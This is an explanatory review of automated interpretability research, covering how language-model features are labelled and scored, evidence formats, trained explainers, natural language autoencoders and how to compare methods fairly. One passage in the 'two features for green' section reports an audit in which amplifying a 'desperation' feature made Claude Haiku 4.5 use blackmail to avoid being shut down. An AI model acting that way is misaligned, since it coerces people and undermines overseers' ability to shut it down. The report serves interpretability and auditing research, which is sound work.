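They compared input and output descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma 2 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

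Liu and colleagues found less agreement. Their agent, DAFI, describes a feature's input and output separately, then writes a third description that connects them. Among 215 features with good descriptions of both sides, only 29% had the same meaning on both. Another 64% had different but related meanings, such as a feature active on tourism that promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". The other 7% had no evident connection, such as a feature active on "progress" that promotes British forms like "whilst" and "enquiry".

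The 29% depends heavily on what counts as the same meaning. Liu and colleagues class a feature as different when it is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes", but a less strict judge could call both the citations and the promoted words "legislation". Neuronpedia's label for that feature, "Legislative codes and statutes", seems adequate. But Neuronpedia labels the feature that is active on "alone" as "Isolation and individualism", which omits that it promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel".

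Asking for two short labels would avoid most of this trouble and make testing easier, since each label could be checked with the test that suits it.

### Scoring an explanation by its effects

Paulo and colleagues describe a late-layer Gemma 2 9B feature that makes the model produce words about reputation. It is active wherever such words are likely to come next, a pattern that is hard to find in excerpts. Its detection score was only 0.6. An explainer given only inputs has to infer which words the subject model was about to produce, while output evidence shows them directly.

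Their intervention score tests explanations of this kind. The subject model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer then estimates how probable the explanation *z* is after reading each continuation:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{amplified text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

The average is over many prompts. If the explanation's log probability is −20 after the normal text and −15 after the amplified text, that pair contributes 5. A strong enough intervention can make any feature look interpretable by forcing the model to repeat one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal intervention strength, which they measure by how much the intervention changes the model's predictions.

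They gave each feature two explanations, one from its excerpts and one from its effects, and scored the first by fuzzing and the second by intervention. The two scores were slightly negatively correlated, so features whose inputs were harder to explain tended to have effects that were a little easier to explain. Real explanations scored higher than mismatched ones and than explanations of features from an SAE with random weights, so the score carries some information.

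The correlation is slight, so many features are still hard to explain either way. The experiment also covers only layer 32 of 42, in the part of the model where Arad and colleagues found most output features, so an early layer might well show no such pattern.

### Neuronpedia's prompt

Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method is meant to handle all of these features with one prompt. Besides the excerpts and promoted tokens, the prompt lists the most active token in each excerpt and the token that follows it. Neuronpedia says the method is an attempt to replicate the one Anthropic used to label features in its attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches an answer.

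The explainer works through the lists in order. If the most active tokens are all the same word or variations of it, the explainer gives that word as its answer. Otherwise it looks for a pattern in the tokens that follow, then in the promoted tokens, and only then in the full excerpts. OpenAI's o3 included its working in one label: "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms → photo captions". "Top positive logits" is the prompt's name for promoted tokens, and 3 is the step number.

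This order produced "say 8" and "cities", the two successes described earlier. Lin expected the method might do worse on subtle patterns over longer texts, though he hadn't yet found an example. He ran it on layers 16 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Output evidence should be most useful in these late layers, so his successes may not carry over to earlier ones.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also shows the explainer promoted tokens and highlighted excerpts together, but asks it to classify the feature first. If the feature relates to reasoning, the explainer must say whether it is best described by its output, a simple input pattern or an abstract one. This at least records which kind of evidence the label is based on. The paper still scores explanations by detection, so a correct label for an output feature could get a low score.

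### Choosing the evidence before writing the prompt

A 2026 experiment took the opposite approach with its Auto-Interpretability Router (AIR), which chooses one kind of evidence for each feature and shows the explainer only that. The eight options are the active token; the token before it; the token after it; a short, medium or long stretch of text around it; the promoted tokens; and the suppressed tokens.

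AIR chooses between the options by using an embedding model to turn each piece of evidence into a vector. An option scores high if a feature's examples resemble one another but not other features' examples. Ten commas are alike, for instance, but commas are also common among other features' examples, so AIR should use the surrounding text instead. The explainer then receives the highest-scoring option with a short, fixed instruction and no worked examples.

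The test used 500 random features from transcoders for Gemma 3 27B. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce what an MLP layer does. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote and scored all the explanations. Each feature had the same fuzzing test for every method, with ten active and ten inactive excerpts.

| Method | Average fuzzing score | Tokens per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's token–value list | below AIR | about 60 times AIR's |
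| *np_max-act-logits* | slightly below AIR | about 9 times AIR's |
| AIR | – | – |
| AIR, filtered | well above AIR | same as AIR |

AIR's best example is a feature that activates on the slash in "coffee/tea" but not on slashes in general. The most active token was the same in every excerpt, so *np_max-act-logits* stopped at its first step and returned "or", which scored 0.45. The router classified a slash on its own as too generic and selected a short stretch of text. The explainer then wrote "coffee or tea, case insensitive", which scored 0.90.

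Both methods failed on a feature for big O notation, which programmers use to describe how an algorithm's running time grows. The feature is active on the "O" in expressions such as O(n). The older prompt again stopped at its first step and produced the label "O". This time the router made the same mistake and passed on only a list of Os, which the explainer labelled "exclamations of surprise or uncertainty". Both labels scored close to chance. Gemini would very likely have recognised the notation with even a few words of context. An explainer with all the evidence could have recovered from a bad first guess, but AIR had discarded everything except the list.

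The accuracy comparison is biased towards AIR because AIR's reported score comes from the best of nine embedding models, chosen on the same 500 features. This can't fully explain its higher accuracy, since all nine versions beat both existing methods. But the nine results aren't independent, because they share the same features, test excerpts and explainer. Choosing the embedding model on one set of features and reporting its score on another would give a fair estimate.

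The filtered result is much less informative. It leaves out features that the router assigned to promoted or suppressed tokens, and features for which no option scored well, because these were expected to get low fuzzing scores. Suppose a quarter of features score 0.50 and the rest average 0.70. The overall average is 0.65, and dropping the low-scoring quarter raises it to 0.70 without improving any label. Showing that the filtered version writes better explanations would require scoring the older methods on the same features.

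Filtering is still useful for deciding which features to label. One of the excluded features is active on text about African history, databases, Python code and Venice. The older methods labelled it "hashtags" and "concepts related to specific, focused subjects", and no label would be better than either. But the filter also removes output features, which may have good explanations that fuzzing can't detect.

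Even for the unfiltered version, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of routing, because AIR also changed the instructions and removed the worked examples. Testing the same short prompt with all of the evidence, or with one kind chosen at random, would show how much the router contributes. The token savings are more convincing, though they don't account for the small amount of compute needed to run the embedding model.

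### When more information doesn't help

AIR's results fit EleutherAI's earlier finding that extra information, including promoted tokens, didn't significantly improve scores. That finding contradicts Gur-Arieh and colleagues less than it seems to, because EleutherAI used detection and fuzzing, which give no credit for describing a feature's effect on the output. For example, adding promoted tokens might change an explanation from "function words and punctuation" to "promotes female pronouns". The new explanation is much better, but the scorer now has to guess where a small language model would expect a pronoun.

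Asking the explainer to reason step by step was no more successful:

| Work | Explainer | Result of adding reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Llama 3 70B | vaguer explanations |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | fuzzing stayed at 0.76, detection went from 0.74 to 0.73, embedding from 0.68 to 0.65 |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | lower simulation scores on 2,000 neurons |

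EleutherAI's reasoning prompt had the explainer list interesting tokens, then shared features of the text, then promoted tokens. An explainer that has to fill in every heading will tend to write something under each, relevant or not. Paulo and colleagues left reasoning out of their main experiments because it took much longer and didn't help.

Choi and colleagues suspect that reasoning made the descriptions less varied, which would matter because their pipeline samples many descriptions and keeps the best. But their reasoning prompt also included two specially written worked examples, while the standard prompt used one drawn from a pool of 19. In a separate test, adding more worked examples also lowered scores, so the examples may account for part of the drop.

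Overthinking is easy to see when the evidence has no pattern. For one Gemma 3 27B feature that Neuronpedia labelled with *np_acts-logits-general*, the most active tokens included "Lookout", "something", "locked" and "DIAG", and the promoted tokens were mostly fragments in other scripts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposed names, states, declarations and "Entity + Specification" in turn, rejected one idea as too abstract, and started again. Neuronpedia stored all of this text as the feature's label, although the label was supposed to be 3 to 20 words long.

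### Two features for "green"

Promoted tokens can also fail to separate features that do different things. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that are active when a model answers "What is the color of grass?" Both have top examples about green in computer code, and both promote words for green, so an explainer would probably give them the same label. But suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

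The difference appeared in the later features each one influences. The first mostly connects to features for hex colour codes, and the second to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

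| Evidence about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Promoted tokens barely helped, but the researchers had chosen features that resembled one another in both their top examples and their promoted tokens, so the features were hard to tell apart from either. The result doesn't show how useful promoted tokens are for an ordinary feature. The gain from downstream features is also uncertain because the test had only ten groups, and it came from Opus predicting effects rather than writing labels.

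The difference can matter to someone auditing a model. Goel and colleagues found several features that could each reasonably be labeled "desperation" and amplified them in Claude Haiku 4.5 during a test in which an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one of the features made the model use blackmail. It connected to other features about acting on desperation, while the rest connected to features about discussing it.

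## Does the format still matter with stronger or specially trained explainers?

Most of the format comparisons so far used explainers from 2024 or earlier, and language models have improved a lot since then. A strong explainer may read any reasonable format equally well, so the choice between brackets and lists would stop mattering. Explainers may also stop improving once they can find whatever pattern the excerpts contain, and only better evidence would help after that. If both are true, researchers should focus on choosing the evidence and worry much less about its layout.

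The results on rendering fit the first idea fairly well. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, changing the layout helped GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini wrote better explanations from highlighted text than from token–value lists, but *FADE* (2025) reports the opposite, with word–activation pairs doing slightly better than delimiters. If layout had a large effect on recent models, the two studies would probably agree on which layout works better.

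### Llama, Claude and people

Paulo and colleagues provide evidence on the second idea by comparing explanations from three models and from people. The table gives median scores. The human explanations and all the simulation scores cover only 100 features.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
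| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Moving from the 8B to the 70B version of Llama raised the fuzzing score by 0.06, more than any change of format in the same work. Moving from the 70B version to Claude made almost no difference. All three models date from mid-2024, so the table can't show whether a 2026 model would do better.

Explainers can get similar scores without being equally good. If the excerpts don't show what a feature does, no explainer can work it out from them. The scorer's errors may also limit how high scores can go. Suppose a fifth of features have no pattern, so every explanation of them scores 0.50. Suppose also that the scorer misjudges 15% of excerpts for the other features, even when the explanation is perfect. The highest possible average is then 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.78, which is barely above what Llama 70B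 achieved.

The simulation scores suggest that the models did miss something. The middle half of the human explanations scored between 0.32 and 0.39, compared with 0.28 to 0.32 for both Llama 70B and Claude. People apparently included details that helped a simulator but made no difference to fuzzing or detection scores. Paulo and colleagues add that Claude might have done better with a prompt optimised for it, so the format may have lowered the stronger model's scores.

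### Newer models, and a harder test

*SAEExplainer* includes a more recent comparison, using Neuronpedia labels from GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The last two date from 2025. The test covered 300 features in each of six layers, two from each of three subject models. One test, like the one used for SAGE, counts how often sentences written from a label activate the feature strongly. The input and output tests are versions of the ones from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. These are averages over the six layers, in percent:

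| Explainer | Sentences that activate the feature | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |

The newer models did much better on inputs. The plateau between Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from a different test, so the two results conflict less than they might seem to. A label as broad as "web development" for the Dart feature can pass a detection test, but it usually fails when a model has to write activating sentences from it.

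On the output test, the newer models gained only about three points. The second idea predicts this if the labels came mainly from excerpts, since a stronger explainer can find more in the excerpts but can't detect effects they don't show.

However, this comparison may not isolate the explainer's effect, because the newer labels may have come from a different Neuronpedia method. Kim and colleagues have the same problem when they measure how much Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agree. The GPT and Gemini labels came from Neuronpedia with different input configurations, so the explainers may disagree simply because they saw different evidence.

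Van der Ben and colleagues controlled this better by switching between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini while keeping the scorer fixed. When they switched explainers, lasting differences between features accounted for 75% of the variation in detection scores on one subject model and 85% on the other. When they drew new excerpts, those shares were only 18% and 7%. Simulation scores also depended much more on the excerpts than on the explainer, while fuzzing scores were unreliable in both cases. The two explainers are of roughly similar strength, so these results are little evidence of what a much better model would add. They suggest that researchers with a decent explainer should check the excerpts before paying for another model.

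### Many attempts and one worked example

Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for several explanations of each neuron, using a different prompt each time rather than looking for a single best one. Each prompt contained a varying number of excerpts, from 10 to 20, drawn at random from the neuron's top-activating examples, and one worked example from OpenAI's 19 neuron puzzles. The researchers then used a simulator to score each explanation on 25 other excerpts and kept the one with the highest score.

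Scores can vary widely between attempts. For the neuron that responds to "stab" and "LAB", the five explanations scored between 0.01 and 0.86. Choi and colleagues chose this neuron as an illustration, so the spread may be unusual, but it is much larger than the largest difference between renderings in Lee and colleagues' work, which was 0.04. Average scores rose quickly over the first few attempts and then more slowly, following a power law. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 attempts correctly predicted the results for up to 50.

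Some of the gain from keeping the best-scoring explanation is luck. When Choi and colleagues retested the winning explanations for 100 neurons on fresh excerpts, the scores changed by 0.04 on average and were often lower. Two formats therefore need the same number of attempts, or the one with more will look better than it is. The comparison with a human expert has the same problem, because the automated explanations that won on 75 of 100 neurons were the best of 25 attempts, while the expert wrote about three per neuron.

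Choi and colleagues also tested how many worked examples to include. On 1,000 neurons, one example led to higher scores than several, however many attempts they allowed. They suspected that extra examples made the explanations less varied, which would hurt a method that picks the best of many, but noted that this can't explain why one example also did better with a single attempt. The example puzzles have neat, artificial patterns, so perhaps seeing several encouraged GPT-4o mini to look for the same kind of pattern in a messier neuron.

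Choi and colleagues next trained GPT-4o mini to write explanations directly from excerpts, using the best of 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, with separate explanations for positive and negative activations. The untrained model needed about 150 attempts to match the trained model's results with 50. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on explanations of 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher still. Explaining every neuron in the subject model cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

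The same kind of simulator selected the winning explanations and measured the improvement, so part of the gain could come from the explainer learning phrasing that works best for that simulator. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trained simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that a person couldn't interpret.

Training also ties an explainer to one format. These models learned from highlighted excerpts with no worked examples. If they did badly on token–value lists, the unfamiliar format could be the reason. A fair comparison would need a separate explainer trained on each format, with the same amount of training data. Testing a new format would then require another training run, whereas a general model needs only a new prompt.

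### Reading the vector instead of the text

Some explainers receive a feature's direction instead of excerpts. The direction is a list of numbers, or vector, and so is the internal state that a language model computes for each word. A researcher can therefore replace a word's internal state with the direction and ask the model what the word means.

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) did this with no training. They asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X", replaced the internal state at "X" in an early layer with a feature's direction multiplied by a scale factor, and let the model complete the answer.

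The scale factor strongly affected the explanations. When it was too low, the model gave contradictory answers, and when it was too high, it gave generic answers about words that refer to something specific. The best value varied between features, so Kharlapenko and colleagues generated 32 explanations per feature at different scales. They ranked these automatically, favouring scales at which the model's later internal state resembled the feature's direction and the model was confident about the first token of its answer.

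Llama 70B judged that the self-explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for a little over half of the features. Kharlapenko and colleagues then checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. When they accepted a description of the general concept, both explanations were right for 35 features, only the self-explanation for 33, and only the Neuronpedia label for 9. Llama had therefore often counted different wording as disagreement. On a stricter reading, only the self-explanation was right for 20 features and only the label for 21. The labels are a weak baseline, since GPT-3.5 wrote them from a few top-activating examples.

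Self-explanation has trouble with features that respond to spelling. For a feature active on words beginning with "Char", Gemma produced definitions that would suit "charity" or "charming". Asking it to repeat "X" four times worked better. The prompt's wording can evidently still matter when the evidence is a vector.

Training makes the vectors easier to read. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, inserted SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B as if they were words and trained several models to produce the matching Neuronpedia labels. They tested the models on 1,550 features left out of training:

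| Source of the explanation | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.451 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained after aligning its vectors | 0.452 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 0.406 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five | 0.364 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.337 |
| Neuronpedia label | 0.433 |

The 70B explainer was no better than the 8B one. It represents words with longer vectors, so it needs a conversion step. It did as well as the 8B model only when Li and colleagues first trained that step to match the two models' internal states. The main difficulty seems to have been reading the vector, and the larger model's general ability didn't make up for reading it badly.

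The trained 8B model also scored slightly higher than the kind of labels it was trained on. This can happen if many mistakes in those labels are random, because a model that learns the general relation between directions and meanings won't reproduce every one. It would be more likely to learn a consistent mistake, such as describing features too broadly.

Meng and colleagues' *SAEVerbalizer* works in a similar way with Gemma 3 models. Meng and colleagues add the feature's direction to the internal state in the middle of a fixed prompt:

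$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

Here *h* is the original internal state, *n* is the typical length of the internal states at that point in the prompt, and *α* sets the strength. They train only the layers after this point, using up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels. The choice of strength matters much less than in the untrained method. Agreement with the reference labels on the main test set stayed between 51% and 54% for values of *α* from 0.1 to 1, though it fell to 19% at 0.01. They retrained the model for each value, so this doesn't show that one trained model tolerates a change of strength.

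Before training, the 27B model agreed with the reference labels for only 1% to 3% of features. After training on 1,500 labels, it agreed for 36%, 74% and 41% of features on three test sets. Training on 48,000 labels raised these figures to 52%, 81% and 56%. Agreement was highest in each case for features that the SAE's own training prioritizes.

With 12,000 labels each, agreement rose with model size, from 20% for the 1B model to 33% for the 4B model and 48% for the 27B model. Each model explained features from its own SAE, so the larger models may not be better explainers. When the 27B model was given the 1B model's features through a conversion step, agreement was 18.2%, about the same as the 17.6% that the 1B model achieved with 24,000 labels. The 1B model's features may be harder to describe, or the conversion may have lost information.

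*SAEExplainer* also starts from Neuronpedia labels but uses real activations to improve them. The explainer proposes six explanations for a feature, and another model writes four texts from each. Training then teaches the explainer to prefer the explanation whose texts activate the feature most strongly over a plausible one whose texts activate it less. For one feature, the original label was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of ten test sentences written from it activated the feature strongly. The final label specified shipbuilding and the Royal Navy, and all ten sentences written from it activated the feature strongly.

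On the three tests above, *SAEExplainer* averaged 48.6%, 73.5% and 67.1%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The first test closely resembles its training, so that lead probably overstates how much better the explanations are. The lead of almost five points on the output test is more impressive because training didn't directly reward performance on that test. Rewarding activation can even hurt output scores. When the researchers raised the number of candidates from two to ten, more test sentences activated the feature, but output scores fell.

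### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder explains a model's whole internal state at one token instead of a single feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models. The first turns the internal state *h* into English, and the second tries to rebuild it from the English alone. The reward for the first model is higher when the rebuilt state *ĥ* is closer to the original:

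$$R = -\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The method therefore doesn't need feature labels or top-activating examples. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same method with Qwen3 8B, using the internal state at a single token in layer 24.

The reward favours any text from which the second model can rebuild the vector, even if the text tells a person nothing useful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested usefulness more directly. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to predict how Gemma 3 27B would behave in experiments where something was changed. They could use a natural language autoencoder, an SAE or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about internal states). None of the three predicted better with any of these tools than without them, and Gemini did significantly worse with the natural language autoencoder and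 the SAE. This isn't a direct test of accuracy, because the explanations may have been accurate but irrelevant to the predictions. But it shows that more evidence about a model's internals doesn't automatically help a strong reader.

### Excerpts behind the vectors

Explainers that read vectors avoid the choice of rendering when they write an explanation, but most of them depend on text elsewhere:

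| Explainer | Text used in training | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | none | agreement with Neuronpedia labels, then by hand |
| Li and colleagues | Neuronpedia labels | simulation and agreement with labels |
| Meng and colleagues | filtered Neuronpedia labels | agreement with filtered labels |
| *SAEExplainer* | Neuronpedia labels, then generated texts | activations and steering |
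| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | summaries of the preceding text | reconstruction of the internal state |

Explainers wrote the Neuronpedia labels after reading excerpts in some format. If that format hid line breaks, for example, the labels might describe a feature that responds to whitespace as "photo credits" or "addresses". A vector reader trained on enough of these labels could learn to make the same mistake without seeing an excerpt.

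According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training natural language autoencoders was unstable when both models began as exact copies of the subject model, so the researchers first trained them on internal states paired with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. The later reward can change what the explanations contain, but a model that starts from summaries may keep describing a passage's topic even where something else, such as a position in a line, would be more informative.

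The format also matters when labels are filtered. Meng and colleagues' judge reads highlighted top-activating examples and keeps only labels that are specific and fit a coherent pattern. This removes many bad labels, but it can also remove features whose pattern is in the model's output or in text outside the excerpt. The same filter also determines which features are in the test, with stricter standards for two of the three test sets. Most of the randomly chosen features that Meng and colleagues inspected had no coherent pattern in their top examples, so 52% agreement doesn't mean that the explainer can describe half of an SAE's features.

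Agreement with reference labels can also understate an explainer's accuracy. Suppose the explainer and the reference label are each right for 80% of features, independently, and never agree when either is wrong. They would then agree on only 64% of features. Meng and colleagues give an example in which the explainer wrote "forever" while Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The strongest token was "forever" in every excerpt, so the explainer's answer was better. Li and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a judge had given their explainer no credit, and attributed only 27 to failures by the explainer. Most of the rest came from faulty reference labels, inconsistent judging, or features that activated too rarely to predict.

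## How can two evidence formats be compared fairly?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether adding activation values to highlighted text improves explanations. A fair test would go roughly like this:

1. Choose features at random, before anyone has seen their explanations.
2. Fix the explainer and its instructions, and the scorer and its prompt.
3. Set aside test excerpts from documents that the explainer will never see.
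4. Write out the same excerpts in both formats, with the values as the only difference.
5. Explain and score every feature under both formats, even if one format fails.
6. Draw new excerpts and repeat.
7. Subtract one score from the other for each feature, and report the average difference with a confidence interval.

The explainer's worked examples have to match the format being tested, but the scorer's prompt should stay the same. In the pipeline from Paulo and colleagues, the explainer and fuzzing scorer prompts both use double angle brackets. Someone testing square brackets could easily change both prompts at once, and a higher score might then only mean that the scorer works better with square brackets.

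*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* recommends using different models as the explainer and the scorer. An explainer might get a concept wrong or use a code that people can't interpret, and a scorer that shares the error or the code would still give the explanation a high score. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B for both jobs. The problem is less serious when both formats are tested with the same explainer and scorer, but rescoring the explanations with a second model is an easy check.

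*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) recommends keeping test data separate from the evidence shown to the explainer. If the two overlap, explanations can score better by copying words from the excerpts, which would probably favour formats that make active words easy to copy, such as a token list.

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) notes that a score depends on how interpretable the feature is as well as on how the explanation was written. Subtracting one format's score from the other's on each feature addresses this problem. If two formats score 0.90 and 0.93 on one feature, and 0.55 and 0.58 on another, the scores differ greatly between features, but the gap between formats is 0.03 on both.

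### How many features are enough?

The fuzzing scores that Paulo and colleagues report for highlighting plus values have an interquartile range of 0.67 to 0.86. In a normal distribution, this range is about 1.35 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation σ is about 0.19 / 1.35 = 0.14. The number of features needed to detect an average gap δ is then roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}, \qquad \sigma_d = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

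Here *σ_d* is the standard deviation of the differences and *ρ* is the correlation between a feature's scores under the two formats. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

If *ρ* is 0.7, *σ_d* is about 0.11. Detecting a gap of 0.03 then takes about 100 features, and a gap of 0.01 takes about 900. The 0.7 is only an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

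| Assumed correlation | Gap of 0.03 | Gap of 0.02 | Gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 170 features | 390 | 1,600 |
| 0.7 | 100 features | 230 | 930 |
| 0.9 | 35 features | 80 | 310 |

A pilot with about 50 features would give a direct estimate of *σ_d*, which is all the formula needs. If the two formats were tested on unrelated sets of features, detecting a gap of 0.03 would take about 350 features in each set.

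With 500 features and a correlation of 0.7, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.014. Paulo and colleagues found a smaller gap, 0.01, between prompts with and without activation values, so even a paired analysis of their data might not have shown whether the gap was real.

When excerpts are drawn several times for each feature, the analysis has to average the differences between formats within each feature first. Five draws for each of 100 features give 500 differences, but differences from the same feature tend to be alike, so they don't count as 500 separate features. If half the variance in the differences comes from the draw, using four draws per feature would cut the number of features needed for a 0.03 gap from about 100 to 65, but it would take 260 explanations per format instead of 100. Estimating an average therefore takes fewer explanations if you add features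 instead of draws. Repeated draws are more useful for finding out which features benefit from a format, since one draw per feature isn't enough to tell a real benefit from luck.

### Choosing a score that notices the difference

A large sample won't help if the score can't detect the kind of improvement that a format produces. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested 18 ways of scoring explanations by damaging a neuron's correct labels in two ways, each of which should lower a reliable score. In one test they randomly removed half of the positive labels, as if the explanation were too narrow. In the other they added wrong positive labels until the total number of positive labels doubled, as if the explanation were too broad.

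Only five scores passed both tests, including F1 and ordinary correlation over a whole dataset. Whole-dataset correlation nearly always fell when the researchers added wrong labels, but it fell only about 60% of the time when they used a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, as Bills and colleagues did for their test excerpts. Balanced accuracy also failed. Real mistakes aren't random like the label changes in these tests, but the results were almost the same when the researchers replaced a label with a real broader category.

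The main cause was that the features were rarely active. If a feature is active in one of 1,000 excerpts, and an explanation fits that excerpt and one other, then half of the explanation's positive predictions are wrong and its F1 score is 0.67. Its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, because it correctly excludes 998 of the 999 inactive excerpts.

Detection scores have the same weakness when the inactive excerpts are random. A researcher could try to correct for this by estimating precision at the feature's natural frequency:

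$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\, t}{\pi\, t + (1-\pi)\, f}$$

Here *π* is the share of excerpts in which the feature is active, *t* is the share of active excerpts that the scorer accepts, and *f* is the share of inactive ones that it accepts. For the feature above, *π* is 0.001. If the scorer accepts all the active excerpts and none of 100 random inactive ones, the estimated precision is 100%. If it accepts one of those 100, the estimate drops to 9%. A sample of 100 is far too small to estimate precision this way, so hard negatives are the more practical test.

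Oikarinen, Yan and Weng found the opposite bias in tests where a model writes new inputs from an explanation. These tests favor explanations that are too specific.

### Ways a comparison can mislead

| Problem | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Test excerpts resemble one format's evidence | Paulo and colleagues tested on the whole activation range, which suits explanations written from that range | report strong and weak excerpts separately |
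| The scorer learned from one format | Choi and colleagues trained their simulator on descriptions written from highlighted text | repeat with an untrained scorer |
| One format helped to choose the features | half the neurons that Lee and colleagues used for simulation had to score above 0.35 with the original prompt | choose features at random |
| Formats use different numbers of tokens | Lee and colleagues' token–value prompts were more than twice as long as their highlighted ones | test equal excerpts and equal tokens separately |
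| Failures disappear | AIR's filtered version left out features that it expected to score badly | count a failure as a chance-level score |

Giving both formats the same excerpts isolates the effect of layout, while giving them the same number of tokens shows which one leads to better explanations for the tokens it uses.

Retrying failures can also bias a comparison. Oikarinen and colleagues had to rerun the image agent MAIA on roughly 10 of 100 neurons in one network and 20 of 100 in another because it had produced no description for them. That is reasonable if users would do the same, but the reruns should count towards the method's cost, and a rival format should get as many attempts.

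### Tests with known answers

A researcher could compare two formats using invented activations that follow a known rule, so that a low score can't be due to the feature having no pattern. For example, the researcher could take ordinary text, assign a high activation to every line break that follows a full stop, and show the result in both formats. If the explainer finds the rule in only one format, the format is very likely responsible. This method would be particularly useful for testing whitespace and long-range context, where it is hard to find real features whose correct explanation is certain.

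OpenAI's neuron puzzles work this way, and Bills and colleagues had a person solve them for comparison. For each format, Lee and colleagues generated three explanations for each of 19 puzzles, but those 57 explanations cover only 19 patterns. The puzzles have been public since 2023, so the training data of newer explainers may include them. Some pipelines also use them as worked examples, but new puzzles would be easy to write.

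*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger test, with over 2,000 artificial functions. Some manipulate numbers or strings. Others imitate neurons by having a language model score how closely a word relates to a subject, such as plants, or to either of two subjects. The scores are slightly noisy because a model produces them. Words that people had linked to the subject averaged 0.85, and unrelated words averaged 0.08.

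In *FIND*, the explainer chooses inputs to a function, sees the outputs and describes what the function does. The best agent failed on 48% of the functions, often because it described the general behaviour but missed exceptions. As designed, *FIND* tests how well an agent investigates rather than how well it reads a prompt. To compare formats, a researcher would have to fix the inputs and show the same results in two layouts.

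The scoring would also need to detect descriptions that leave out exceptions. In one of *FIND*'s tests, a model picks which of three input–output pairs matches a description, and the other two pairs come from other functions. The description "gives a country's capital" would pass on "Germany, Berlin" even if the function returned nothing for countries in Asia. *FIND* therefore also asks explainers to identify such exceptions.

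More realistic tests use actual networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes compiling a simple program into a model's weights, so that the model runs exactly that program, and training an ordinary model to follow a predetermined explanation. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng used neurons with known roles, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron represents a named class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct explanations above wrong ones, with 1 being perfect. Ordinary correlation reached 0.88, compared with 0.66 for correlation on top-activating and random inputs.

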